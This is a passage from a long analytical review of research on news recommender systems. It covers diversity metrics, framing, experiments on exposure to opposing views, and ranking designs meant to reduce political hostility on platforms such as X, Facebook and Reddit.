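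The scores depend heavily on how finely researchers sort the articles. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues used MIND's broad categories, such as "sports", topic calibration averaged about 0.6. With narrower categories, such as American football, it rose to about 0.8 for the same recommendations. A score of 0.6 therefore means little unless the publisher says which categories it used, and two publishers can't compare scores unless they used the same ones.

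### Adding the angle of a story

Two articles on the same topic can differ in what they treat as the issue. One may present the road charge as a cost to households and another as a way to clean up the air. Researchers call this angle a frame. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, built a recommender that can favour or avoid the frames a reader already knows:

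score = predicted interest + λ × similarity to the frames in the reader's history

A language model assigned each article one of 15 frames, such as "economic" or "fairness and equality". A positive λ gives readers more of the frames they already read, and a negative λ gives them unfamiliar ones. The researchers used adapted RADio measures to test the system on click data from Globo, a Brazilian media company, and the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*.

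On the Brazilian data, the system without frames ranked an article the reader had clicked above one they had not clicked 78% of the time, and the distance between the recommended frames and those in the reader's history was 0.69. Setting λ to −1 raised the distance to 0.78 but lowered this accuracy to 67%. Setting λ to −0.4 produced most of that increase, raising the distance to 0.76, and lowered accuracy only to 75%.

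On the Danish data, setting λ to −0.4 raised the distance from 0.63 to 0.67 and lowered accuracy by about two points. Lowering λ further to −1 made both figures worse. The Danish readers had less to gain, since they had already seen nearly 12 of the 15 frames on average, compared with fewer than 4 for the Brazilian readers.

Some of the apparent variety in these figures may be labelling error. The language model identified the frame correctly in 67% of articles from the American collection it was trained on, and in 53% of a set of Portuguese-language articles. It was especially weak on morality, fairness and quality of life, yet it assigned about half of the Danish articles to morality or fairness and more than a quarter of the Brazilian ones to quality of life.

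Changing the frame also tended to change the subject. A reader interested in the road charge might get a crime story with an unfamiliar frame instead of a new angle on the charge. Dattawad and colleagues suggest that a second control to hold the subject steady might solve this, but they have not tested it.

### Crude labels and missing data

The original MIND experiment used even rougher labels. To count alternative voices, the software looked for people named in an article and treated anyone it could not match to a Wikipedia page as a minority voice. This method would count the night cleaners, but it would also count the owner of an obscure parking company and miss a well-known politician from an ethnic minority. Vrijenhoek and colleagues themselves call it "largely oversimplified".

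To measure representation, the software counted mentions of politicians and parties. Columns for and against the charge therefore count as the same viewpoint if both discuss the mayor, and an attack on a party counts as representation of it. The researchers measured activation with an off-the-shelf tool that rates how positive or negative a text is. They had no correct labels to check these measurements against, so they could not say how often the software was wrong.

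Better language models will help with some of these tasks, and platforms such as X already use language models to label posts. Vrijenhoek thinks publishers could use them too, but warns that they can repeat stereotypes. Even with a more accurate model, people would still have to decide who should count as marginalised, and whether a publisher should guess people's ethnicity at all. In 2021 Vrijenhoek and colleagues noted that existing software often treats gender as having only two values and misclassifies transgender people. They wanted audits and disclosed criteria for any system that promotes one group's voices.

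Researchers also lack suitable data. In a thesis, Vrijenhoek counted 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 in which researchers built and tested a news recommender. Of these, 98 used MIND, far more than used any other dataset. Only about 30% of MIND's articles are news, and the rest cover subjects such as sport, food and lifestyle. Most of the news is American, so a system trained on it to balance political views learns about two parties. The dataset has no labels for viewpoint or style, and researchers can't easily add these labels because the links to the full articles have expired.

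None of the four most widely used public datasets covers a national election, when a democratic recommender would matter most. *Ekstra Bladet* chose a period without one so that unusual behaviour would not distort the data. Each dataset covers at most three months, which makes it hard to study gradual changes, and contains little information about who the readers are, which makes it hard to find out whether a system works badly for a particular group. A more recent Brazilian dataset, one of the two that Dattawad and colleagues used, was designed for research on normative diversity and has more political news. But most of its categories are abbreviations for Brazilian states, so topic calibration on this dataset largely measures where a story comes from.

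The datasets do record clicks well, and this affects which systems researchers build. When *Ekstra Bladet* released its data for an international competition in 2024, the organisers encouraged entrants to consider other values but chose the winning system by how well it predicted clicks. Vrijenhoek argues that another one-off dataset would not solve the problem, because the viewpoints and groups that matter differ between countries and change over time. She would prefer continuous data sharing between universities and newsrooms.

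There is also a legal argument for public funding, since European human rights law makes states the "ultimate guarantor" of media diversity. The European Union's data laws currently do little to help. The Digital Services Act, for example, lets researchers obtain platform data to study risks, but probably not to build better recommenders.

### Models that contradict one another

Even with perfect data, no recommender could satisfy all the models. Suppose 80% of the city site's columns oppose the road charge and 20% support it. A reflective page would keep that ratio, an equal page would split the space evenly, and an inverse page would give 80% to supporters. An even split would match the deliberative target exactly and score 0.27 against each of the other two. The models also conflict over tone, because an article can't be both impartial and provocative.

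Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for a democratic recommender, and Vrijenhoek and her co-authors let each news organisation choose its model. A publisher can also combine models. For example, Vrijenhoek and her colleagues imagine a large site that reserves one box, headed "A different perspective", for a critical selection. A site could also aim for balance over a week instead of on every page.

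This flexibility weakens the case against ranking by clicks. If every model is legitimate, a publisher that follows clicks can call itself liberal, and the measures will show that it stays close to its readers' habits. The measures can show whether a recommender serves a stated purpose, but that purpose has to be justified separately. Vrijenhoek acknowledges that companies may choose flattering measures and use them to avoid regulation. She answers that defining a measure forces a company to state which feature it cares about, what it compares the list with and what result it wants. Outsiders can criticise those statements without seeing the code.

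The measures are also easier to use for checking a recommender than for running one, because they apply to a whole list and most ranking software scores articles one at a time. One solution is to build the list step by step, adding whichever article brings the mix closest to the target. But Vrijenhoek points out that if a system used this method to reflect the strength of political parties, it might always put an article about the largest party first.

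### Whether the measures assume too narrow a view of journalism

Møller Hartley and Petrucci's *Diversifying for Democracy* examines 57 articles on diversity in news recommendation, published between 2011 and 2024, to identify their assumptions about journalism. Until about 2018, computer scientists mostly presented diversity as a way to keep readers from getting bored. Later articles presented it as a defence against filter bubbles and a requirement of democracy. The methods changed less than the justification, and most studies still measured diversity as a range of topics or of political positions from left to right.

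Møller Hartley and Petrucci mention RADio as an attempt to go further, and its measures of fragmentation and alternative voices do go beyond topics and party politics. But in practice RADio tested viewpoints by counting politicians and parties, so part of the criticism applies to it too. A range of topics and opinions also doesn't guarantee that readers see reporting that exposes abuses of power, which is one of the press's main jobs in a democracy.

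Another assumption is that each site should be diverse by itself. Many people read politics in one place and sport in another, and a sports reader who keeps getting political stories may leave. Publishers can't easily correct for this because they don't know what their readers see elsewhere. RADio has the same limitation, since its fragmentation metric compares only people who use the same service. This objection is weaker for a social platform that supplies most of a person's news.

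The deepest disagreement is over what counts as democratically useful. Vrijenhoek and her co-authors regard MIND's large share of lifestyle and sport as a defect, because their measures apply mainly to political and other serious news. Møller Hartley and Petrucci reply to this line of research that lighter journalism also has a civic role, because it gives people practical help, connects them to a community and starts conversations about shared values. A feature on how families manage without a car might do more for the debate on the road charge than another column by a councillor. Such a piece fits Helberger's participatory model, but none of the five measures would capture its contribution to the debate.

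Møller Hartley and Petrucci also object that "diversity by design" lets computer scientists settle a question that belongs to journalists and editors. Vrijenhoek largely agrees. She developed further measures in workshops with editors as well as engineers, and says technical teams should not define diversity alone. In 2021 she and her co-authors had already warned that formulas can't capture the full meaning of contested social ideas. In her thesis, she defends "consciously imperfect solutions", which everyone involved understands to be limited and can improve later. This is a reasonable defence of using formulas to help editors notice what their software is doing, but it would not justify giving those formulas control of the front page.

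Finally, Møller Hartley and Petrucci point out that a varied page doesn't ensure varied reading. People can scroll past a column they disagree with, or read it and reject it. Vrijenhoek accepts that her measures are still "theoretical" in this respect, because they describe what a recommender shows, and it remains unclear how much they would influence what people choose to read.

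## What readers did when they were shown more diverse news

Several groups of researchers have tested whether people read a more varied selection of news when they are shown one, and whether it changes what they know or think. We can learn little about viewpoint diversity from evidence about topic diversity, because readers might welcome a film review in a list full of football but resent a column supporting the road charge in a list that has only columns against it.

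### Varied topics on a Dutch news site

In *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026) tested topic diversity on NU.nl, a free Dutch news site, for two weeks in January 2025. The site's editors had worried that personalisation would narrow the range of subjects readers saw. The editors kept control of the top eight places on the homepage, and the experiment changed only the personalised lists further down the page and in the app.

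The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of four versions of these lists. One had no diversification. Another took the best match for the reader from each of the site's six sections in turn. The other two started with twice as many articles as the list needed and repeatedly removed the one whose text most resembled the rest. One of these used BERT, a language model, to compare the articles' meanings, and the other compared articles by the distinctive words they shared.

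| Version | Click rate | Average similarity of the items | Usual number of sections in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversification | 11.61% | 0.17 | 2 |
| Rotation through sections | 10.74% | 0.16 | 5 |
| Text-based, using BERT | 11.91% | 0.11 | 3 |
| Text-based, using distinctive words | 11.62% | 0.13 | 2 |

The BERT version got about three more clicks per thousand than the undiversified lists, and rotation got about nine fewer. The site's daily traffic figures imply click rates of 6% or less, so the differences between versions are more informative than the rates. Rotation had to include sections that a reader didn't care about, and the second article from a section was often much like the first. The BERT version could leave a section out. It mainly cut back on football, and the site's "General" section received a larger share of clicks even though the software recommended it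 less often.

In March 2025 the researchers surveyed visitors to the app's personalised page, all of whom saw the BERT version in the first week and the undiversified list in the second. On a five-point scale, readers rated the BERT lists as more relevant (3.69 against 3.38) but not more varied (3.48 against 3.67, a difference that could be due to chance). Only 182 people answered in the first week and 184 in the second, about 1.5% of those asked, and they may not be typical. The comparison also holds only if the two weeks were otherwise alike.

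For a publisher, this is good evidence that some variety need not reduce clicks, at least over a fortnight. It doesn't show that readers will accept opposing views, which this kind of software may remove as near-duplicates. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of another personalised news service, also cautions that clicks are an incomplete measure of attention.

### Different opinions on the same subject

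Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, came closer to testing viewpoints. They worked with Blendle, a Dutch service that offers articles from many publishers, and randomly divided 2,076 of its active users into two groups. For two weeks, users who finished one of 24 selected articles saw three opinion pieces on the same subject below it. One group got the pieces whose wording was most relevant to the subject, while the other got those whose frames differed most in the problem they described, what they blamed for it, how they judged it and what they proposed to do about it.

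Readers opened something from the relevant set 31% of the time and from the diverse set 25% of the time, a statistically significant difference. The click rate for individual articles also fell, from 11% to 8.7%, but that difference was not significant. Mulder and colleagues conclude that reading behaviour was largely comparable in the two groups. That seems to understate the difference, since both rates fell by about a fifth. But readers who opened a diverse recommendation were about as likely to finish it and to mark it as a favourite as those who opened a relevant one.

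Some readers may have skipped a piece because it had little to do with what they had just read, so the lost clicks don't prove that people avoid opinions they dislike. The researchers had set the software to maximise diversity and ignore relevance, which cut the average relevance score from 0.58 to 0.27 in their tests before the trial. A milder setting might have kept more readers, but the researchers had no time to test one.

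It is also unclear how much the lists differed in opinion. The software inferred frames from subject labels, the positive or negative tone of paragraphs, and sentences that contained suggestions. The researchers checked the results with a measure based on the articles' subjects, but did not ask readers whether they had noticed different views. Eighteen of the 24 articles were about coronavirus, which dominated the news during the trial, so the findings may not apply to disputes that divide people along party lines. The participants were also unusually willing to follow recommendations, because the researchers had chosen people who had clicked on at least four in the previous two weeks.

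In the diverse group, readers opened articles with pictures more often than articles without them, and articles that displayed more "hearts" from other users got more clicks. Neither pattern was significant in the group that received the most relevant articles. Better articles may attract both more hearts and more clicks, but a publisher that wants people to read about an unfamiliar view has reason to give the article a good picture.

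### Five weeks with a politically balanced app

Neither of these trials measured whether diverse news changed readers' attitudes. Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022) built a phone app to test this in *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*. The app carried articles from six German-language Swiss outlets, from the left-wing weekly *WOZ* to the right-wing *Weltwoche*, and hid which outlet each article came from. Participants used it for five weeks. One group saw articles from across the political spectrum, with slightly more from the centre. Another saw articles that matched their own politics, and a control group saw everything in chronological order.

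The software placed each article on the spectrum by averaging its readers' political positions, with extra weight for those who liked or saved it. The label therefore described the article's readers, and only indirectly its argument. The control group was the largest because its members had to read articles first to provide these labels.

People largely read what the app offered. The diverse group read articles further from their own politics, with an average distance of 0.43, compared with 0.35 in the chronological group and 0.21 in the narrow group. Yet the three groups gave similar answers when asked whether the app covered several political opinions, and they found the news about equally useful.

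The main finding is that the diverse group reported more tolerance than the others after the five weeks. Its members, especially conservatives, agreed more strongly with the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views." Heitz and colleagues conclude that diverse recommendations may reduce polarization.

The study gives only weak support for this. The researchers recruited 265 people but analysed only 151, nearly all of whom had used the app for at least three hours. Of these, 28 were in the diverse group, 35 in the narrow group and 88 in the chronological group. The researchers assigned a fifth of participants to each of the two smaller groups, so about 53 people should have started in each. Those who kept using the diverse app may have been more tolerant to begin with, and the researchers had not asked them the question beforehand. Leaving out most of the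 people who had hardly used the app also weakens the finding that the groups spent similar amounts of time in it.

The published estimates also suggest that the diverse app had a less encouraging effect on liberals. They imply that, compared with the chronological app, it raised agreement by about 1.4 points on the five-point scale for the most conservative reader. This gain shrinks as readers become more liberal and disappears just past the middle of the political scale. For the most liberal reader, the estimates imply a loss of about 1.1 points. With 28 people in the group, the estimates at both extremes are unreliable, but the study can't support the claim that diverse news makes everyone more tolerant.

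The researchers found no effect on political participation or on how knowledgeable people considered themselves. They found a hint that the app shaped tastes. The diverse group expressed somewhat more interest in news about opposing views, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The narrow group expressed somewhat more interest in news about majority views, but the statistical model behind that result explained very little of the variation.

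### Small parties before a German election

The same team then tested whether a recommender could affect an election. In *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2023) studied readers in Lower Saxony, Germany, during the four weeks before the state election on 9 October 2022. On the project page, Universität Hamburg's *When AI Selects Political News*, the researchers warned participants that the app might alter their party preferences. They said they had planned three groups of different sizes so that any effects on the parties would cancel out.

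*When Recommender Systems Select Political News*, by Lischka, Heitz and colleagues, compares 65 people who saw news as the outlets published it with 78 who saw news about small parties first. The second group read more about the Greens, the Liberals and other small parties. The groups also differed in what they knew about the Liberals and the far-right party, and the 2023 paper links exposure to small parties with greater knowledge of their candidates.

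Party preferences did not differ between the groups. Votes for the Social Democrats did differ, but in a further analysis only people's preferences for the party before and after the trial predicted those votes, not which version of the app they had used. According to the 2023 paper, people who read a lot about a party sometimes changed their attitudes towards its issues. The reading may have changed their attitudes, or they may have read more because their attitudes were already changing.

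The trial had only 143 participants, so it could easily have missed a shift of a few percentage points, which could decide an election. The software also selected articles by the parties they mentioned, so some of the extra coverage may have been hostile to those parties. The result on knowledge is more useful to a publisher that follows a participatory or deliberative model, because such a publisher wants voters to know who is standing without pushing them towards anyone.

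### Emotional language and minority voices

In *It ain`t easy*, Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of emotional language and alternative voices in news articles, two of the qualities that Vrijenhoek and colleagues had proposed measuring. They divided 715 people into six groups, one for each combination of two levels of emotional language and three levels of alternative voices. They then measured support for a policy, tolerance of its outcome and of other groups, and political participation.

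snurb.info (2024) describes the procedure in a report of a conference talk. The participants, who lived in the Netherlands, explored articles about a proposed transgender law in an experimental news app and then voted on it. This is a good subject for the test, because the people most affected are a minority whose voices a critical recommender would promote.

The effects were very small at best after the researchers accounted for people's backgrounds and existing attitudes. The most extreme versions may also have made the app less satisfying to use. This study deserves more weight than the Swiss one because it was much larger and the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. But it measured the effect of a single session, and opposite reactions could have cancelled out in the averages if hearing from transgender people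 won over some readers and annoyed others.

Small effects might build up over months of reading. Mattis (2025) raises this possibility in a doctoral thesis, *Nudging News Engagement*, after finding that readers were about 1.5 times as likely to click on an article when an app nudged them towards it. In one week-long study in the thesis, nudges also improved people's memory of environmental news. But effects can also fade, and even the Swiss trial was too short to show which happens.

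### Following the other side on Twitter and Facebook

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a randomly chosen group money to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted messages from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups, with conservative messages for Democrats and liberal ones for Republicans.

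The researchers surveyed everyone again at the end of the month. Republicans who had followed the liberal account had become more conservative in their views on policy. The estimated shift ranged from 0.11 to 0.59 standard deviations, depending on how closely people had paid attention to the account. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not significant. Researchers call a shift away from the views a person has just seen a backlash or boomerang effect.

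Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, ran a larger experiment on Facebook. In early 2018 Levy surveyed 37,494 American users and invited randomly chosen groups to subscribe to liberal or conservative news outlets. About half of those invited to follow opposing outlets subscribed to at least one. Users and Facebook controlled everything else about the feeds, and Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets even when they had subscribed to them.

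About two months later, 17,635 people completed a second survey. People whom Levy had offered opposing outlets were less hostile to the other party than people offered like-minded ones. In a 2020 presentation of the results, Levy put the difference at 0.58 degrees on the feeling thermometer, or 0.96 degrees for those who subscribed. By comparison, the gap in Americans' feelings towards the two parties grew by 4 to 11 degrees from 1996 to 2016, and in another experiment a month away from Facebook reduced it by about 2 degrees.

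The effect was real but small. It is a difference between two kinds of subscription, so it may combine some warming among people who followed opponents with some cooling among people who followed their own side. More than half of the original participants did not complete the second survey. Levy found no evidence that the outlets' political leaning changed people's opinions on 20 questions about the news of the day.

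### Why the results differ

The two experiments contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Bail and colleagues measured policy positions, while Levy's positive result concerns feelings about the parties. Someone could read the other side's case for gun control, reject it more firmly than before, and still conclude that its supporters are decent people. The results conflict directly on political opinions, which changed among Republicans on Twitter and did not change on Facebook.

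The source of the messages may explain part of this. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points out that Levy used news outlets. A news report may contain an argument or an unfamiliar fact, whereas a politician's post often attacks the reader's own party. The Twitter accounts also reposted media organisations, though, so the difference was in the mix of messages.

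Choice may matter too. Levy's participants could refuse an outlet or stop following it, while Bail and colleagues paid people to keep following an account they had not chosen. A recommender falls between the two, because readers don't ask for each item but can scroll past it. Bail's participants were also frequent Twitter users who identified with a party, so they were probably more committed than the average Facebook user. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so we can't tell which was responsible.

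The Swiss study also measured a different outcome, so its finding that conservatives seemed to benefit need not contradict the other results. A person can relate to another opinion and still hold their own more strongly than before. Heitz and colleagues also suggest that their readers may have avoided a backlash because they did not know that software was choosing articles for their politics.

Backlash does not appear to be the usual response to opposing views. Some other experiments have found it, but many have not, and the political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock argued in 2018 that such effects "are the exception, not the rule". *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* (Stagnaro and Amsalem, 2025) tested the related idea that people ignore or argue away facts that don't suit them. More than 1,000 Americans were given many facts about gun control, some supporting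 their opinion and some challenging it. According to AlphaGalileo's *Bridging Political Debates*, people read and remembered the unwelcome facts as well. But they had a modest financial incentive to do so, which a news site can't offer its readers.

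## The case for ranking to reduce hostility between political groups

Showing people more varied news changed little in most of these experiments, and on Twitter it seems to have hardened some opinions. Some researchers therefore want recommenders to aim directly at better relations between political groups. Stray (2021), in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, suggested that the objective may need to include measures of polarization, because software that maximises something else can create conflict as a side effect. Stray thinks social media are probably not a primary driver of nationwide polarization, but could still be a useful place to intervene.

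### Keeping the disagreement and reducing the contempt

*The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, 2023) proposes reducing affective polarization, or hostility between political groups, while leaving disagreement about policy alone. The proposal borrows from peacebuilders, who try to reconcile hostile groups without force, and it distinguishes constructive from destructive conflict. In a constructive conflict, people fight over an issue but recognise their opponents' dignity. In a destructive one, each side comes to see the other as immoral and threatening, and the conflict can outlast its original cause. For example, a city can argue about a road charge for years without harm, but the argument becomes dangerous when drivers decide that cyclists despise working people and cyclists decide that anyone with a car is selfish.

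They focus on ranking because it influences what people write. Some politicians and publishers have said they adopted more divisive language because it got them a larger audience. Deleting posts does little about this, since most divisive posts break no rules. They want platforms to stop ranking posts in sensitive settings by comments, shares and time spent, and to give more prominence to exchanges that connect people.

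Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, call the general goal "bridging", meaning increasing understanding and trust across divides so that people can argue, deliberate or cooperate productively. In ranking, this usually means favouring content that people on opposing sides both value. They don't want everyone to move to the political centre. They also don't want to simply show people more posts from the other side, partly because of the backlash that Bail and colleagues found.

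### How bridging changes a ranking

Suppose the city site has data on the share of the charge's opponents and the share of its supporters who approve of each item. It could rank items by the average of the two shares or by their product.

| Item | Opponents who approve | Supporters who approve | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column against the charge | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.09 |
| Interview with night cleaners | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.21 |
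| Explainer on the charge's cost | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Video of the mayor's cat | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |

The first three items have the same average but different products, because the product equals the square of the average minus the square of half the gap between the sides. For the column, that is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If two items have the same average, the one with the larger gap always has the lower product.

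The product also doesn't depend on the size of each side. If opponents of the charge make up 80% of readers, then 74% of all readers approve of the column and only 50% approve of the explainer. A count of likes would put the column well ahead, but the products stay the same.

Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that the rule can favour items, such as cat videos, that please everybody without improving political debate. A site would probably have to apply it only to political items. A platform could also use a formula other than the product, or a signal other than approval. For example, it could look for contempt in the text of posts. It could also put a feeling thermometer in the feed, as Stray has proposed, and learn which items tend to come before warmer answers.

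X already uses a relative of bridging in Community Notes, a feature that lets users attach notes to posts that might mislead. Contributors rate each other's notes, and X displays a note only if people with different viewpoints have found it helpful. The software relies on matrix factorization, a standard recommender technique that explains a table of ratings by assigning a few numbers to each person and each item. In outline:

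predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software finds the viewpoint numbers that best explain who agrees with whom, without being told who is on the left or right. To simplify, suppose that ratings run from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5, that all raters are equally generous, and that they fall into two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. If one camp rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, a note viewpoint of 0.5 accounts for all the ratings, so the note's helpfulness is 0. This is true even if the first camp has nine times as many raters and a simple count would show 90% approval. A note that both camps rate 1 has a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.5.

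In this simplified version, a note approved by 90% of one camp and 10% of the other would have a helpfulness of 0, and so would a note approved by 50% of each. Community Notes therefore sets a high bar that a note can pass only with support from both camps. It also rates notes for helpfulness, which is different from measuring whether a feed makes people less hostile.

### Scoring posts with a social-science scale

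Approval from both sides takes time to collect, and a recommender has to place a new post immediately. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, had a language model judge the text instead. They started from a scale that political scientists use in surveys to measure anti-democratic attitudes. It has eight parts:

- hostility towards the other party
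- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- wanting to keep a social distance from opponents
- judging facts by which party they help

Jia and colleagues turned the scale into instructions for human coders, whose scores agreed closely with one another. They then turned it into prompts for the language model GPT-4, which scored each post on all eight parts. The sum of these scores correlated at 0.75 with the human scores.

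An experiment tested the idea by showing 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans different versions of a prepared feed of political posts. Moving high-scoring posts down reduced hostility towards the other party by 0.25 standard deviations compared with an engagement ranking, and replacing those posts reduced it by 0.20. In a later experiment with 558 people, a feed that used GPT-4's scores also reduced hostility by 0.25 standard deviations. Participants did not rate these feeds as worse or see them as a threat to free speech.

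This method lets outsiders read the scale and object to it, which is harder to do with a model trained on clicks. However, political scientists designed the scale to measure people's beliefs, and a post that quotes a threat to condemn it may look much like one that makes a threat. People also don't normally read a prepared feed entirely about politics.

### Ten days on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to people's own feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension reordered the For You feed before the user saw it. A language model flagged any political post that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

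The 1,256 people who completed the study used X with an unchanged feed for three days, then spent seven days in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved flagged posts so far down that people rarely reached them, which cut exposure by 91%. In the other, it added flagged posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Jia, who worked on both studies, told Northeastern Global News that the team had avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship.

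*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), the study's preprint, reports that in a survey the day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals almost reach zero, so either result alone would be shaky. Together they are more convincing, because the effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Oddly, a 91% cut in flagged posts and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size. The margins of error are wide enough to explain this, or the added posts may have been unusually provocative.

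People who saw fewer flagged posts were also less angry and sad while scrolling, by 4 to 5 points out of 100, but the survey afterwards found no difference in emotions. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though they accept that a larger study might find one. The participants were all Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and already saw some political content. Nobody measured whether the warmth lasted.

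### Six months on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries with help from a panel of experts, and added two methods of their own. They then randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to one of the five rankings or to a control group with the platforms' usual feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered what the ranking groups saw on Facebook, Reddit and X.

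Two rankings used Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. "Uprank Bridging" moved posts and comments up if they showed reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect or curiosity. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also moved them down for features such as insults, threats, fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage.

The other three brought in new posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that didn't fit people's image of the parties, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable. Add News filled up to 15% of the feed with stories from 95 reliable outlets. A quarter of the stories came from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from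 right-leaning ones and half from the centre.

The table shows each ranking's effect compared with the control group. Hostility and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day.

| Ranking | Hostility | Reported experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 | −0.37 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
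| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | −0.46 | −0.14 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.37 | −0.20 | +0.32 |

The main result is that hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankings. The measure combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties averaged about 40 degrees, and the rankings reduced it by 1.5. The researchers compare this with the gap's growth in the United States over recent decades, about 0.6 degrees a year. At that rate, the reduction would equal two and a half years of growth.

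This result is fragile. The combined measure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the thermometer result alone is not. The study had ten main outcomes, and the reduction in hostility would not be significant after a strict correction for testing that many. About half of the reduction came from people cooling towards their own party rather than warming to the other, so it is not quite comparable with Piccardi and colleagues' 2-degree change, which was in warmth towards the other party only. Among people who had not used X before the rankings changed, the reduction was 0.015 and not significant. Adding people who used X for up to five minutes a week brought it back to 0.027, so it is unclear how much the result depends on X.

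Only two of the five rankings, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", had significant effects on hostility by themselves. The estimates for the other three are in the same direction but could be due to chance, as could the differences between the two Perspective rankings. Pooling all five made it easier to detect a small effect, and the researchers had committed to doing so in advance. But a platform would have to choose one ranking, and the pooled result only shows whether redesigned feeds can reduce hostility at all.

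Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to bridging as Ovadya and Thorburn define it, yet it had the smallest estimated effect. This is weak evidence against bridging, because the ranking used a language model's guesses about what Republicans and Democrats would like, and the researchers did not systematically check those guesses against the opinions of actual members of either group.

### What the rankings cost

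Engagement fell on Facebook and Reddit, as might be expected when platforms stop optimising for it, but people spent more time on X under four of the five rankings. X's feed was evidently not maximising the time these people spent, which fits Milli and colleagues' finding that users disliked the political tweets it selected.

The pooled time figures match, to within a thousandth of a minute, those that Stray and colleagues give for the two Perspective rankings alone, so one set is probably a mistake. A simple average of the five separate results would be a loss of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a gain of 0.13 on X. These changes are in the same directions as the published ones, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

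Readers' reported experiences got slightly worse. The survey asked people whether, on each platform in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something bad for the world or been badly affected by something. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, possibly because news can be upsetting and because both showed people posts from accounts they did not follow. Add News was also one of the two rankings that reduced hostility, so reducing hostility this way conflicts with the view that a recommender should give readers what they want. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking had no significant effect on experience, so the conflict may be avoidable.

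News knowledge did not change either, even among people who received extra news. It was tested narrowly, by asking which of five recent headlines were true, but the result would still disappoint an editor who wants better-informed citizens. The researchers also found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence, though general trust in other people rose a little.

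The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants spent an average of about 5.5 minutes a day in the browser on Facebook, 3 on X and less than 2 on Reddit, so the extension may have left much of their social media use unchanged. A phone version might have a larger effect.

Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey in January, three to four months after the rankings began. People in the control group were just as likely to stop answering, so the drop-out probably did not cause the effect. But those who remained were unusually patient volunteers, and more than 60% of the sample leaned Democratic, so the results may not hold for other people.

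### Whether hostility is the right target

Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that polarization looks like the central threat to democracy only if one ignores inequality. Political identities overlap with social groups that differ greatly in power. A thermometer gap doesn't distinguish anger about losing a privilege from anger about being denied a right. According to a summary by their research centre, Kreiss and McGregor think polarization is often a sign that a democracy is starting to confront its inequalities. They object to treating Black Lives Matter and Stop the Steal, the campaign against the 2020 election result, as equivalent poles. Salon's *Political polarization isn't the real problem in America* (2023) adds that much polarization research looks back to an age of consensus that excluded most women and people of colour.

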